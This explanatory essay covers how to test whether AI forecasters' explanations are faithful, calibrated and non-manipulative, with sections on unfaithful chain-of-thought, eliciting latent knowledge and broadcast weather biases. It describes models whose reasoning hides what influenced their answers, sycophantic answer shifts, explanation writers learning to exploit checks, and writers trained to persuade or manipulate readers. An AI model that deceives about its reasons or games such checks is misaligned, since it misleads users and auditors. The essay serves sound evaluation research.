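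Answers may also vary between calls. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so most of its inconsistency wasn't random. A tester should measure this variation for the predictor in use before deciding how large a gap counts as a failure.

### Reasons that produce the number

Scientist AI does some of this checking as it calculates an answer. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements and can arrange them in a chain or network, for instance putting the grid connection before machinery testing and testing before production. The system randomly sets each statement to true or false according to the Predictor's probabilities. It then uses the Predictor to calculate the probability of the main statement given those values, repeats the process and averages the results.

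With only the grid statement, about 40% of draws would be "true" and contribute 0.60, and the rest would contribute 0.10. The average would approach 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.025 after 100 draws. Bengio and colleagues compare the record of these statements to a proof sketch.

When a source makes a claim, they also require the Explainer to include, as a possible explanation, that the claim is true. If the company has announced that the factory will be connected by June, the Explainer must propose the statement "The factory will have a grid connection by June" as well as any other explanation for the announcement.

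During training, errors in these intermediate probabilities also change the Predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible rationale that didn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective would penalize. The earlier paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes measuring an explanation's internal coherence by the joint probability of its statements. On its own, that measure would favour short, safe explanations, since five independent statements with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.59.

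A number calculated this way automatically passes the coherence test, apart from sampling error. It may still fail the completeness test, because the Explainer might never propose the backlog. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and the design treats both kinds of answer as the Predictor's output. If the system displays a direct answer and generates the statements afterwards, those statements are not the reasons behind the number. A product should therefore record which method produced the displayed number.

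Errors can also enter when the underlying statements are turned into prose. An explanation writer might receive "grid connection by June: 0.40" and write "It will likely have a grid connection by June." Because the user reads this sentence rather than the accurate record, the tester should apply the four tests to the final text, even when the underlying statements have already passed them.

### Consistent explanations can still be unfaithful

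An explanation can agree with every probability the predictor gives and still misdescribe how the predictor reached its answer. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility to readers.

An explanation can pass all four tests while citing a reason the predictor never used. The predictor might have arrived at 0.30 because most factories in the region open late, without using the backlog, and still give the backlog a sensible effect when the tester asks about it. If the operator then cleared the backlog, a reader of the explanation would expect the forecast to rise, but it might stay at 0.30. An investor deciding whether to buy shares may care mainly that the stated reasons are true and have the right weight, but someone auditing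 the predictor needs to know whether those reasons affected the number.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, which received news articles with each question and wrote out its reasoning before answering. They removed articles one at a time and looked for changes in both the forecast and the reasoning. In 23% of the cases where removing an article changed the forecast a lot, the reasoning did not change to reflect this. Across all cases, the correlation between the two kinds of change was only 0.22.

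The model's reasoning concealed the influence of false evidence less often, in only 2.9% of cases where the researchers inserted fabricated articles. A tester who only planted misleading evidence would therefore have trusted this model's reasoning much more than a tester who removed real evidence would have.

Another experiment made a 32-billion-parameter version answer before it had written any reasoning. Most of its answers and confidence levels were the same as those it would have given after reasoning. The reasoning still made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but for many questions the model seems to have chosen its answer before writing it.

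*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. The experiment gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to particular answers. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints designed to trigger sycophancy, the average was 53.9%. A user's opinion could therefore change a system's answer without appearing in the reasons the system gives.

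Young also used a keyword search to compare the models' private reasoning with the answers they wrote for the user. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answers did so in only about 28.6%. Young interprets this as suppression, though answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and may leave out many things for that reason. Either way, a user who saw only the answer would miss the hint's influence.

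These percentages depend heavily on the measurement method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on sycophancy hints some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, and that argument could be the real reason for the answer. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer.

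Other evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models classify people by, for instance, whether they had heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a person who differed in one or two respects, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured

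(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, they remove 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 27% of the errors. For the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

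Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones that had given the same answer. They suggest that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. Giving the explanation writer separate weights has the drawback of losing this access. A builder could reduce the loss by having the frozen predictor list reasons and letting the separate writer only rephrase them.

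No single test can establish that an explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for an identical question, which makes it hard to infer the model's reasoning by comparing runs. The most useful approach for a forecaster is probably to remove evidence and run each version of the question several times, because this shows what affects the predicted probability under realistic conditions.

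### How coherent are AI forecasters?

The coherence test assumes that the predictor's own probabilities are consistent with one another, and often they aren't. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues devised ten consistency checks for forecasters, including the coherence test, which they call "expected evidence". They generated sets of related questions from forecasting sites and news articles and asked each question separately. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed four of these checks. An inconsistency counts as a failure if it is at least as large as giving a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

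| Check | Failures, forecasting-site questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| A statement is no more likely than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |
| The parts give the whole (expected evidence) | 47% | 45% |

With failure rates this high, a failed test is only weak evidence that an explanation is misleading. Suppose 10% of explanations are misleading, and the coherence test fails 90% of those and 45% of the good ones. Only 18% of the explanations that fail would be misleading. If the predictor were more coherent and only 5% of good explanations failed, that share would be 67%. A tester should therefore run the check on the predictor's own numbers first, because if they already disagree, the explanation isn't the source of the inconsistency.

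Newer models vary widely in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar put their stock-return questions to 15 models, including several released in 2026. Their measure can be read as the largest change any one probability needs when the set is made coherent with the smallest possible changes. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding questions that linked two stocks increased the inconsistency, which matters because the relevance and coherence tests also depend on linked questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simpler checks of outcomes within a single event, such as whether they rated Bitcoin at least as likely to pass $200,000 as $220,000, but passing these checks doesn't show that a predictor will handle conditional questions well.

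Coherent forecasts can be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar's more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but someone who is certain of a single wrong outcome is also perfectly coherent. A predictor that always returns 0.5 would pass the coherence test too, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. In Paleka and colleagues' data, forecasters' scores on the third check in the table correlated strongly with their Brier scores, at 0.92 on the site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the expected evidence check, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

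A coherence failure can come from a model's reasoning as well as from its numbers. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for belief entrenchment on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way further reasoning will move its estimate, because it could have made that change already. If high initial estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is probably using its reasoning to support its first answer rather than to test it. Like the other coherence checks, this test doesn't require known outcomes.

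Making a predictor's probabilities consistent with each other does not reliably make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* used GPT-5.1 with web search and trained a smaller model to revise groups of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This reduced three kinds of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

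A predictor trained on outcomes may also produce fewer false alarms than a general chat model. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, even though the training didn't target consistency.

### Mistakes the tests can't catch

The four tests compare an explanation with the predictor, so they can't detect a mistake that appears in both. For example, the company's loan might depend on a permit it hasn't received, while every news article calls the factory fully funded. If the predictor gives the claim that the factory is fully funded a probability of 0.95 and the writer calls it almost certain, the explanation passes. Scoring sub-claims against outcomes or checking them against loan documents could expose the error. A second predictor with different information might also help,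 provided that the tester asks it all the questions instead of mixing answers from the two.

Training the writer to pass the tests would create a further problem. Suppose a writer can choose from 20 false but encouraging claims, and the predictor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one. A writer rewarded for both high ratings and passing the tests would learn to use the claims that the predictor gets wrong. The average failure rate would fall, but the remaining errors would mostly be ones the tests couldn't find.

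Paleka and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its probabilities to pass particular checks. The forecaster became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. For training, they suggest choosing checks at random or having an adversary look for checks the model will fail. A builder could train a writer the same way, and keep some tests out of training so that they still provide independent evidence.

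### Knowledge that may not reach the explanation

The tests also assume that Q(c) reflects whatever the predictor has learned about c. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this could be false. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor receives a camera's view and a planned set of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked normal. The predictor would need internal information about the tampering to predict that video correctly, but the video wouldn't reveal the tampering.

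People could add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on simple cases where they know the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the reporter is needed. If the people who provide the training answers sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

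The authors' organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says the core difficulty is learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The two models may divide the world differently. A person thinks of the diamond as inside or outside the building, whereas a predictor might represent what is at every point in space. That example is easy to translate, but others may not be.

In the factory case, the predictor's main forecast might draw on subtle patterns in the grid operator's records, while its answer about the June connection reflects what a well-informed person would say. If it returned 0.70 for the connection, the text's "likely" would pass the confidence test. The coherence test might still catch the problem, because the parts would combine to 0.45 instead of 0.30. But if the conditional probabilities also reflected human opinion, their errors could happen to make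 the total correct.

Bengio and colleagues respond that Scientist AI keeps "someone said X" separate from "X is true", so a user can ask about the truth rather than about what people would say. It describes observed and hidden facts in the same language, which they expect will help the Predictor answer unfamiliar questions as intended. They also argue that requiring the Explainer's statements to improve predictions discourages reasons that only sound good.

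They acknowledge that this only partly mitigates the problem, since some of the Predictor's internal information might never appear in the Explainer's statements. Their safety argument doesn't require a full solution because it covers only harms that would take many coordinated errors. It might not cover misleading an investor about one factory, which could take only a single consideration missing from those statements.

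According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the intuitive answer will often be more precise than an explainable one, but generally uninterpretable. The paper compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges its everyday movements by intuition. A builder who allowed only forecasts that the stated reasons fully explained might therefore make the predictor less accurate.

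Reading a model's internal activations could recover some of this information. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on their forecaster's activations. When they altered the evidence, the probes predicted whether the forecast would rise or fall in 84% of cases, including some where the written reasoning hid the influence. But a reader who knows that something lowered the forecast still doesn't know what it was.

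If the completeness test reveals a gap and the tester can't identify the missing reason, the product can at least show the size of the gap. For the factory, it could add: "The reasons above suggest a 43% chance. The predictor's forecast is 30%, and we could not explain the difference."

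## Rewarding explanations by how well readers predict

An accurate, complete explanation can still mislead readers through its tone, so checking its claims doesn't show what readers will conclude from it. A more direct test is to ask readers for their own forecasts after they read the explanation, then score those forecasts. A developer can also train the explanation writer on this score instead of on ratings. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*.

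### Scoring the reader's forecast

In their notation, z is a text, x is a question related to it, and y is the true answer. The reader function f(x, z) gives the probabilities that someone assigns to the possible answers after reading the text. The reward for the text is

log f(x, z)_y,

the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts lead readers to make calibrated forecasts. This depends on the readers, so a model could be calibrated for doctors but not for their patients.

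This is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, text that leaves readers at 0.7 gets an average reward of −0.61. Text that oversells and pushes them to 0.9 averages −0.76, however much they enjoy it, and overly cautious text that leaves them at 0.5 averages −0.69.

Scoring each reader separately also penalizes flattery that averaging their forecasts would hide. If hopeful readers end up at 0.9 and doubtful readers at 0.5, their average forecast is 0.7, but their average score is −0.73.

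As with any proper score, luck can outweigh these differences on a single question. A forecasting product could avoid this noise by using the predictor's probability p instead of the outcome. If the reader's forecast is r, the reward becomes

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The developer could calculate this without waiting until 2028 to find out what happened at the clinic. But any errors in the predictor would carry over into the reward, so the developer should also test the writer on questions with known outcomes.

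### How the training works

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and questions from a trivia dataset. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph, for example, about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel.

The first stage, summary distillation, taught Llama to express uncertainty. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs and had another model, Claude 2, combine them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. For example, if six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the combined text might give that answer a 75% chance. They then trained Llama to imitate the combined texts.

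The second stage used reinforcement learning on 40,000 other questions. The model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader made a forecast from it, and training made high-reward paragraphs more likely. Asking Claude to read every paragraph would have been expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One listed the answers the paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability.

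Because this reader judged each answer separately, its probabilities could add up to more than 1. A paragraph that led it to give 0.9 to each of three answers would earn −0.11 whichever of them was right. The researchers therefore subtracted

λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities|

from the reward, and proved that the result is still a proper score when λ is greater than 1. They also penalized drift from the model produced by the first stage.

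One test question was what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A version of Llama trained for factual accuracy answered "the Maxim machine gun" without hedging. The calibrated version gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the machine gun and 25% to the silencer. It still put most of the probability on wrong answers, but its readers would know to look the answer up.

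### How well calibrated were the readers?

The table compares the reader-trained model with the version trained for factual accuracy. ECE is the expected calibration error of the readers' forecasts, except for the biographies, where it covers every factual claim in the text.

| Test | Accuracy, fact-trained | Accuracy, reader-trained | ECE, fact-trained | ECE, reader-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
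| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| *Jeopardy!* questions | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.088 |
| School and college science | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The improvement carried over to subjects and a type of writing that the model hadn't trained on, but calibration there was still poor. On biomedical questions, the simulated reader's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 34 percentage points.

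The comparison also makes the reader reward look more important than it was. The fact-trained model was not trained to express doubt, and the automated tests set its confidence at 100%. This was reasonable, since human readers interpreted its texts the same way, but any model that expressed some doubt would have done better. With human readers, the first stage alone brought ECE down to 0.163 and the reader reward then lowered it to 0.116, so the reader reward accounts for only about a sixth of the total difference. Part of the gain in biography accuracy may also come from vagueness, since Band and colleagues noticed that their calibrated models made more claims that were correct but imprecise.

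### When readers can copy the number

Readers in Band and colleagues' study had to get their probabilities from the text, but a forecasting product shows the predictor's number next to the explanation. If every manager copies the predictor's 38%, the balanced explanation and the one-sided one get the same reward because neither affected the managers' predictions.

One response is to reward only what the text adds. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a model to pick out findings that an existing recommendation had missed. In one task, the recommendation was a risk score that a vision model had calculated from a chest X-ray, and the findings came from the radiologist's report. They define the value of the findings as

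(expected payoff of the best decision using the findings and the recommendation) − (expected payoff of the best decision using the recommendation alone).

The model earned nothing for findings that weren't in the report, and full reward for staying silent when there was nothing useful to add.

This works when the text contains information that the recommendation lacks. But an explanation writer usually has the same evidence as the predictor. If the predictor has used that evidence perfectly, no explanation can improve on its number, so the value for the main question is zero. The formula also assumes an ideal decision-maker, so it can't detect text that misleads ordinary people.

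Another option is to hide the number during training, as *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did with trivia answers. A "listener" model accepted or rejected each response with the answer blanked out, based mainly on how confident the response sounded. Training favoured responses that led the listener to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and it treated accepting a wrong answer as the worst result. In a test, human readers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and did not reject significantly more correct ones.

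Hiding a forecast from readers is hard because the explanation's wording can reveal it. An explanation might say that success is "a little less likely than not", or describe the evidence in a way that makes the answer obvious. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to help people tell whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The explanations listed features to look for and never gave a verdict, but their wording could still imply one. A hint to notice "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while a hint about informal language suggests a human one. Some readers may therefore have followed the implied verdict instead of judging the post themselves.

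If the tester asks related questions, readers can still be shown the number. In the clinic example, the tester could ask, "If another similar clinic had installed this system, what is the chance that it would have cut missed appointments by at least 10%?" Four of the twelve known clinics did, so suppose the right answer is about one in three. Readers of the balanced explanation might say 0.35, which scores −0.64 on average. Readers who heard only about the four successes might say 0.60, which scores −0.78, so the tester can detect the slant even if everyone copies the 38% for the main question.

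### Do simulated readers behave like people?

Training requires far more forecasts than developers can collect from people, so most of the readers have to be simulated. If vivid writing doesn't affect the simulated readers' forecasts, training won't penalize a writer for misleading people with vivid stories.

Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers, who read posts along with explanations by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict these judgments, and trained Qwen 3.6 to write explanations by rewarding it when the simulator predicted that people would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained another version in the same way, but with judgments from Qwen playing a participant. Qwen was a poor stand-in for the volunteers because it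 was right 76.4% of the time.

In a randomized test with 693 new participants, people were right 63.7% of the time when using explanations trained on human judgments and 55.1% of the time when using explanations trained on Qwen's judgments. People using explanations trained on an AI judge's preferences did no better than guessing, at 51.0%. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the participants.

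The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the best ones helped. Another model, which gave its own verdicts, was right on 85.7% of test posts. People who copied those verdicts would have done better than people who used any of the explanations.

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) reports similar trouble simulating people who read science news. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after reading. A language model told to answer like a student was far too accurate and never said it didn't know. They then gave the model varied personas, made it answer from brief notes instead of the full article, and let it spread probability over the answers, including "I do not know". Its overall pattern of answers then closely matched that of real students, but the correlation between its gains and theirs was only 0.26.

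The simulator was still good enough to help choose training examples. Human readers of the resulting articles closed 78% of the gap between their first score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for readers of a strong alternative. The difference was barely statistically significant. Readers also preferred the new articles in 87% of comparisons, so text that teaches people more isn't necessarily less popular.

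Claude's confidence correlated only at 0.626 with human readers' confidence, even for Band and colleagues' paragraphs, which often stated percentages. This figure may be too high, because the researchers removed five of their fifteen annotators for agreeing too little with Claude. Some of those five may have been careless, but others may have interpreted phrases such as "fairly confident" differently. A builder should fit the simulator to forecasts from a broad range of real readers. The builder should also collect new forecasts during training, because the writer will gradually learn to produce text unlike anything in the original data.

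### Improving one forecast while distorting another

A text can lead readers to the right answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose hopeful managers tend to stay at 50% after reading a balanced explanation of the 38% forecast. The writer could lower their estimate to 38% by hinting that the supplier is in financial trouble, which would raise their average score on the main question from −0.69 to −0.66.

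The hint would also change what the managers believe about the supplier. If the supplier has a 99% chance of surviving the year, and their estimate of that chance falls from 98% to 80%, their score on that question drops from −0.06 to −0.24. The loss is six times the gain, but it affects the writer only if someone asks about the supplier.

The choice of questions therefore determines what the training protects. Soós and colleagues warn that optimizing articles for a set of questions could sacrifice nuance and scientific caution. A builder could draw questions at random from the list used to check an explanation's coverage, add some whose answers the explanation shouldn't change, and hide from the writer which ones readers will answer. The builder should also check the scores for each type of question, since a good average can hide a serious distortion in one type.

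### Does the writer gain a stake in what people believe?

Scientist AI's designers want its Predictor to gain nothing from the effects of its answers, and Requirement 3.36 rules out training it on those effects. A reward based on readers' forecasts depends directly on one of them, what people believe after reading. The requirement doesn't cover a separate explanation writer, but the reason for the requirement might still apply to one.

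One objection is that the writer must learn how wording changes readers' beliefs. A developer could use the same method to train a writer to persuade, by rewarding it when readers believe a chosen answer instead of the true one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their model learned to use an authoritative tone and more detail when it was correct. If a writer is confident but wrong, the same skills could make its errors more convincing.

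The reward can also favour misleading text that produces accurate beliefs. If managers tend to add seven points to any forecast they read, a writer could bring them back to 38% by making the evidence look weaker than it is. The score would improve, but a manager who noticed would have good reason to feel manipulated.

The risk is greater if readers can influence the outcome. A writer trained on outcomes from real customers could earn reward for self-fulfilling explanations. For example, managers might stop using the scheduling system after reading that it would probably fail.

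However, every explanation changes beliefs, and approval training also rewards a text's effect on people, with a reward that depends much less on the truth. A proper score doesn't reward hope or doubt for its own sake. The developer can also train the writer only on questions whose outcomes are already settled, using paid readers who don't know the answers. The writer then can't increase its reward by influencing events, because the readers' beliefs can't change the outcomes.

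This reply is convincing for training on settled questions, but not for training on live customers, and it doesn't remove the concern about persuasive skill. A builder using this method should therefore keep the writer's weights separate from the predictor's and reject explanations whose claims fail the checks, even if readers forecast well after reading them. A more cautious builder could avoid rewarding changes in belief. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, describes a system that rewrites an answer with hedging phrases chosen to match a calibrated confidence level.

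### Auditing explanations without training on them

A builder can also use readers' forecasts purely as a test. The tester recruits people similar to the product's users, asks whether they hope for or doubt the event, and randomly assigns each person to one of three displays: the number alone, the number with the product's explanation, or the number with an explanation that uses the same evidence to argue in the other direction. Everyone then gives their own probability.

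These invented results are for the clinic's 38% forecast, with equal numbers of hopeful and doubtful readers.

| Display | Hopeful readers' average | Doubtful readers' average | Overall average | Average gap between each group and 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 42% | 34% | 38% | 4 points |
| Number with explanation | 50% | 26% | 38% | 12 points |
| Number with opposing explanation | 33% | 43% | 38% | 5 points |

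The overall average is 38% in every row, so a tester who looked only at that column would find nothing wrong. The separate averages show that the explanation moved each group eight points further in the direction it already favoured, which suggests that the writer adapts its text to the user's opinion. Among hopeful readers, the two explanations led to averages 17 points apart, a measure of how much the prose can steer people when the displayed forecast stays the same.

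The comparison with the number-only group is essential because readers may have good reasons to disagree with the predictor. A manager might know that the clinic is about to lose its receptionist. Random assignment spreads such knowledge roughly evenly across the three groups, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they read.

If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the tester needs about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 880 to detect a two-point difference. To get reliable results for hopeful and doubtful readers separately, the tester needs that many of each per group. Since a large sample on one question reveals little about the writer's other explanations, the tester should spread readers over many questions and allow for differences between questions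 in the analysis, as Shu and colleagues did for their posts.

Some of the questions should have outcomes that are already known but that participants can't look up. The tester can then check whether an explanation that moved people away from the predictor's number made their forecasts better or worse. Paying participants for accuracy on these questions gives them a reason to report what they believe. If they were paid for staying close to the displayed number instead, they would have a reason to copy it, and the explanation would appear harmless.

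## Displaying the answer and choosing between versions of the interface

After the predictor has returned 38% and the explanation has passed its checks, the product can still change what the clinic's manager reads. It might round the number, replace it with a word, hide it, or revise it when the manager objects. The product team also decides which version of the interface to keep.

Bengio and colleagues write Q for the probability the Predictor computes and Q̃ for the output the system releases. Q̃ can also be "noprediction", meaning the system declined to answer. A builder should record both Q and Q̃ for every question, because a test of Q alone would miss any change made before the answer is displayed.

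### Rain forecasts on television

Weather forecasting has a long record of such changes. Government forecasters and broadcasters publish rain probabilities for the same places, and anyone can check whether it rained.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts at 42 locations. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. It made 4,930 of these forecasts, and rain followed about 270 of them, compared with the 986 expected if they had been calibrated.

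One explanation is commercial. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but don't mind unexpected sunshine. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that if its rain forecast were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a technical explanation. The channel's forecasters edited the probability indirectly, by changing a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then adjusted the underlying weather variables as little as possible to match. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the tool seems to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

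Both explanations could be true. A crude tool could have created the bias, and a company that heard few complaints about unexpected sunshine would have had little reason to fix it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why judging forecasts only when a notable event occurs rewards exaggeration. If only rainy days are scored, a 20% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.64 and a 5% forecast has 0.90, so the exaggerated 20% forecast looks better. A product team that reviews forecasts mainly when users complain can reward exaggeration in the same way without intending to please anyone.

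Curry suggests that the bias is precautionary, since getting caught without an umbrella is worse than carrying one needlessly. But people can already allow for this when they decide what to do. If getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it makes sense to take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. Someone who sees 20% when the unbiased figure is 5% will carry an umbrella needlessly on most of those days. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) gives the example of farmers, who lose more from false alarms because they need dry days for harvesting. A model that often predicts drizzle on dry days leaves them few days to harvest, even though it does well on a standard measure of accuracy.

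In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared the channel's forecasts with those of the US National Weather Service, using nearly 13 million forecasts from those two and a third provider. In the cooler half of the year, the Service's next-day forecasts had a Brier score 47% better than always giving the average frequency of rain, and the channel's score was 42% better. In the warmer half, the improvements were 36% for the Service and 33% for the channel. Differences in timing favoured the Service in some regions, but it also did better where the timing matched. The Service's 20% forecasts for the next day were very close to calibrated in the warmer months, although most of its other probabilities were not well calibrated.

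Broadcasters sometimes understate the chance of rain instead of exaggerating it. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) found that two media sources in Oklahoma City often gave a 0% chance of rain on days that turned out wet. PRI's *Bad weather* (2008) describes how a fifth-grader in Missouri and her father recorded local television forecasts for seven months. Silver's article reports that in a study of Kansas City television, forecasts of certain rain were wrong a third of the time.

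| Source of forecasts | Displayed chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, same day, 2004–06 (Bickel and Kim) | 20% | 5.5% |
| The Weather Channel, 1–9 days ahead, western US, 2008–10 (Bickel and colleagues) | 20% | 16% |
| The Weather Channel, next day, 2008–10 (Bickel and colleagues) | 70% | 84% |
| Two Oklahoma City media sources, 1–7 days ahead, 1994–95 (Brooks and colleagues) | 0% | about 12% |
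| Kansas City television (Curry) | 100% | about 67% |

The first two rows cover different lead times and places, so they don't show that the channel's bias shrank. Viewers' complaints can't explain the Oklahoma City figures, because there it rained on days that had been forecast to be dry. The weather record shows that displayed probabilities can be badly wrong for several reasons, and checking them against outcomes reveals the error whatever its cause.

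### Scoring what the user sees

If a calibrated predictor gives a 5% chance of rain, showing 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Showing 20% instead adds (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, which raises the expected score to 0.07. The predictor's score stays at 0.0475, so auditing only the predictor would not reveal the error.

The remedy is to score the displayed value as well as the computed one. A hundred settled forecasts displayed as 20% would usually be enough to catch an error of this size, because about 20 of the events, give or take 4, should happen if the display is accurate, and only about 5 would happen with the error. The tester can also average (Q̃ − Q)² over all the answers before any outcomes are known. If the predictor is calibrated, this average is the expected increase in mean squared error from displaying Q̃ instead of Q.

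Ordinary rounding does little harm. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared error, and about 0.0008 on average if the probabilities are spread evenly. It does more harm near the ends of the scale, where 4% becomes 0% and a single occurrence proves the forecast wrong. Bickel and Kim recommend five-point steps from 5% to 95%, which avoids claims of certainty. Finer steps can also be useful. CustomWeather, the third provider in the later study, gave probabilities in one-point steps, and in most cases rain was slightly more frequent at each higher step.

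A product that seeks users' approval might round 45% up to 50% for someone hopeful and down to 40% for someone doubtful. A company might also avoid numbers that users dislike. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it thought people would interpret that as a lack of knowledge. But a 50% forecast was informative, since it rained only about a fifth of the time. Replacing a calibrated 50% with 60% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.01. Logging the predicted and displayed numbers, the rounding rule and any opinion the user expressed would make both practices detectable.

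### Words instead of numbers

Many products use words such as "likely", but people interpret them very differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combined several studies and found average values of about 66% for "likely", 85% for "very likely" and 21% for "not likely". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

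A vague word can therefore mislead much more than rounding. If a product describes the colds project's 7% chance of success as "possible", a reader who takes that to mean 42% has an expected Brier score 0.35² ≈ 0.12 worse than one who sees the number. The label isn't false, and hopeful users would probably rate it higher than "very unlikely", so a team that chose labels by user ratings might well keep it.

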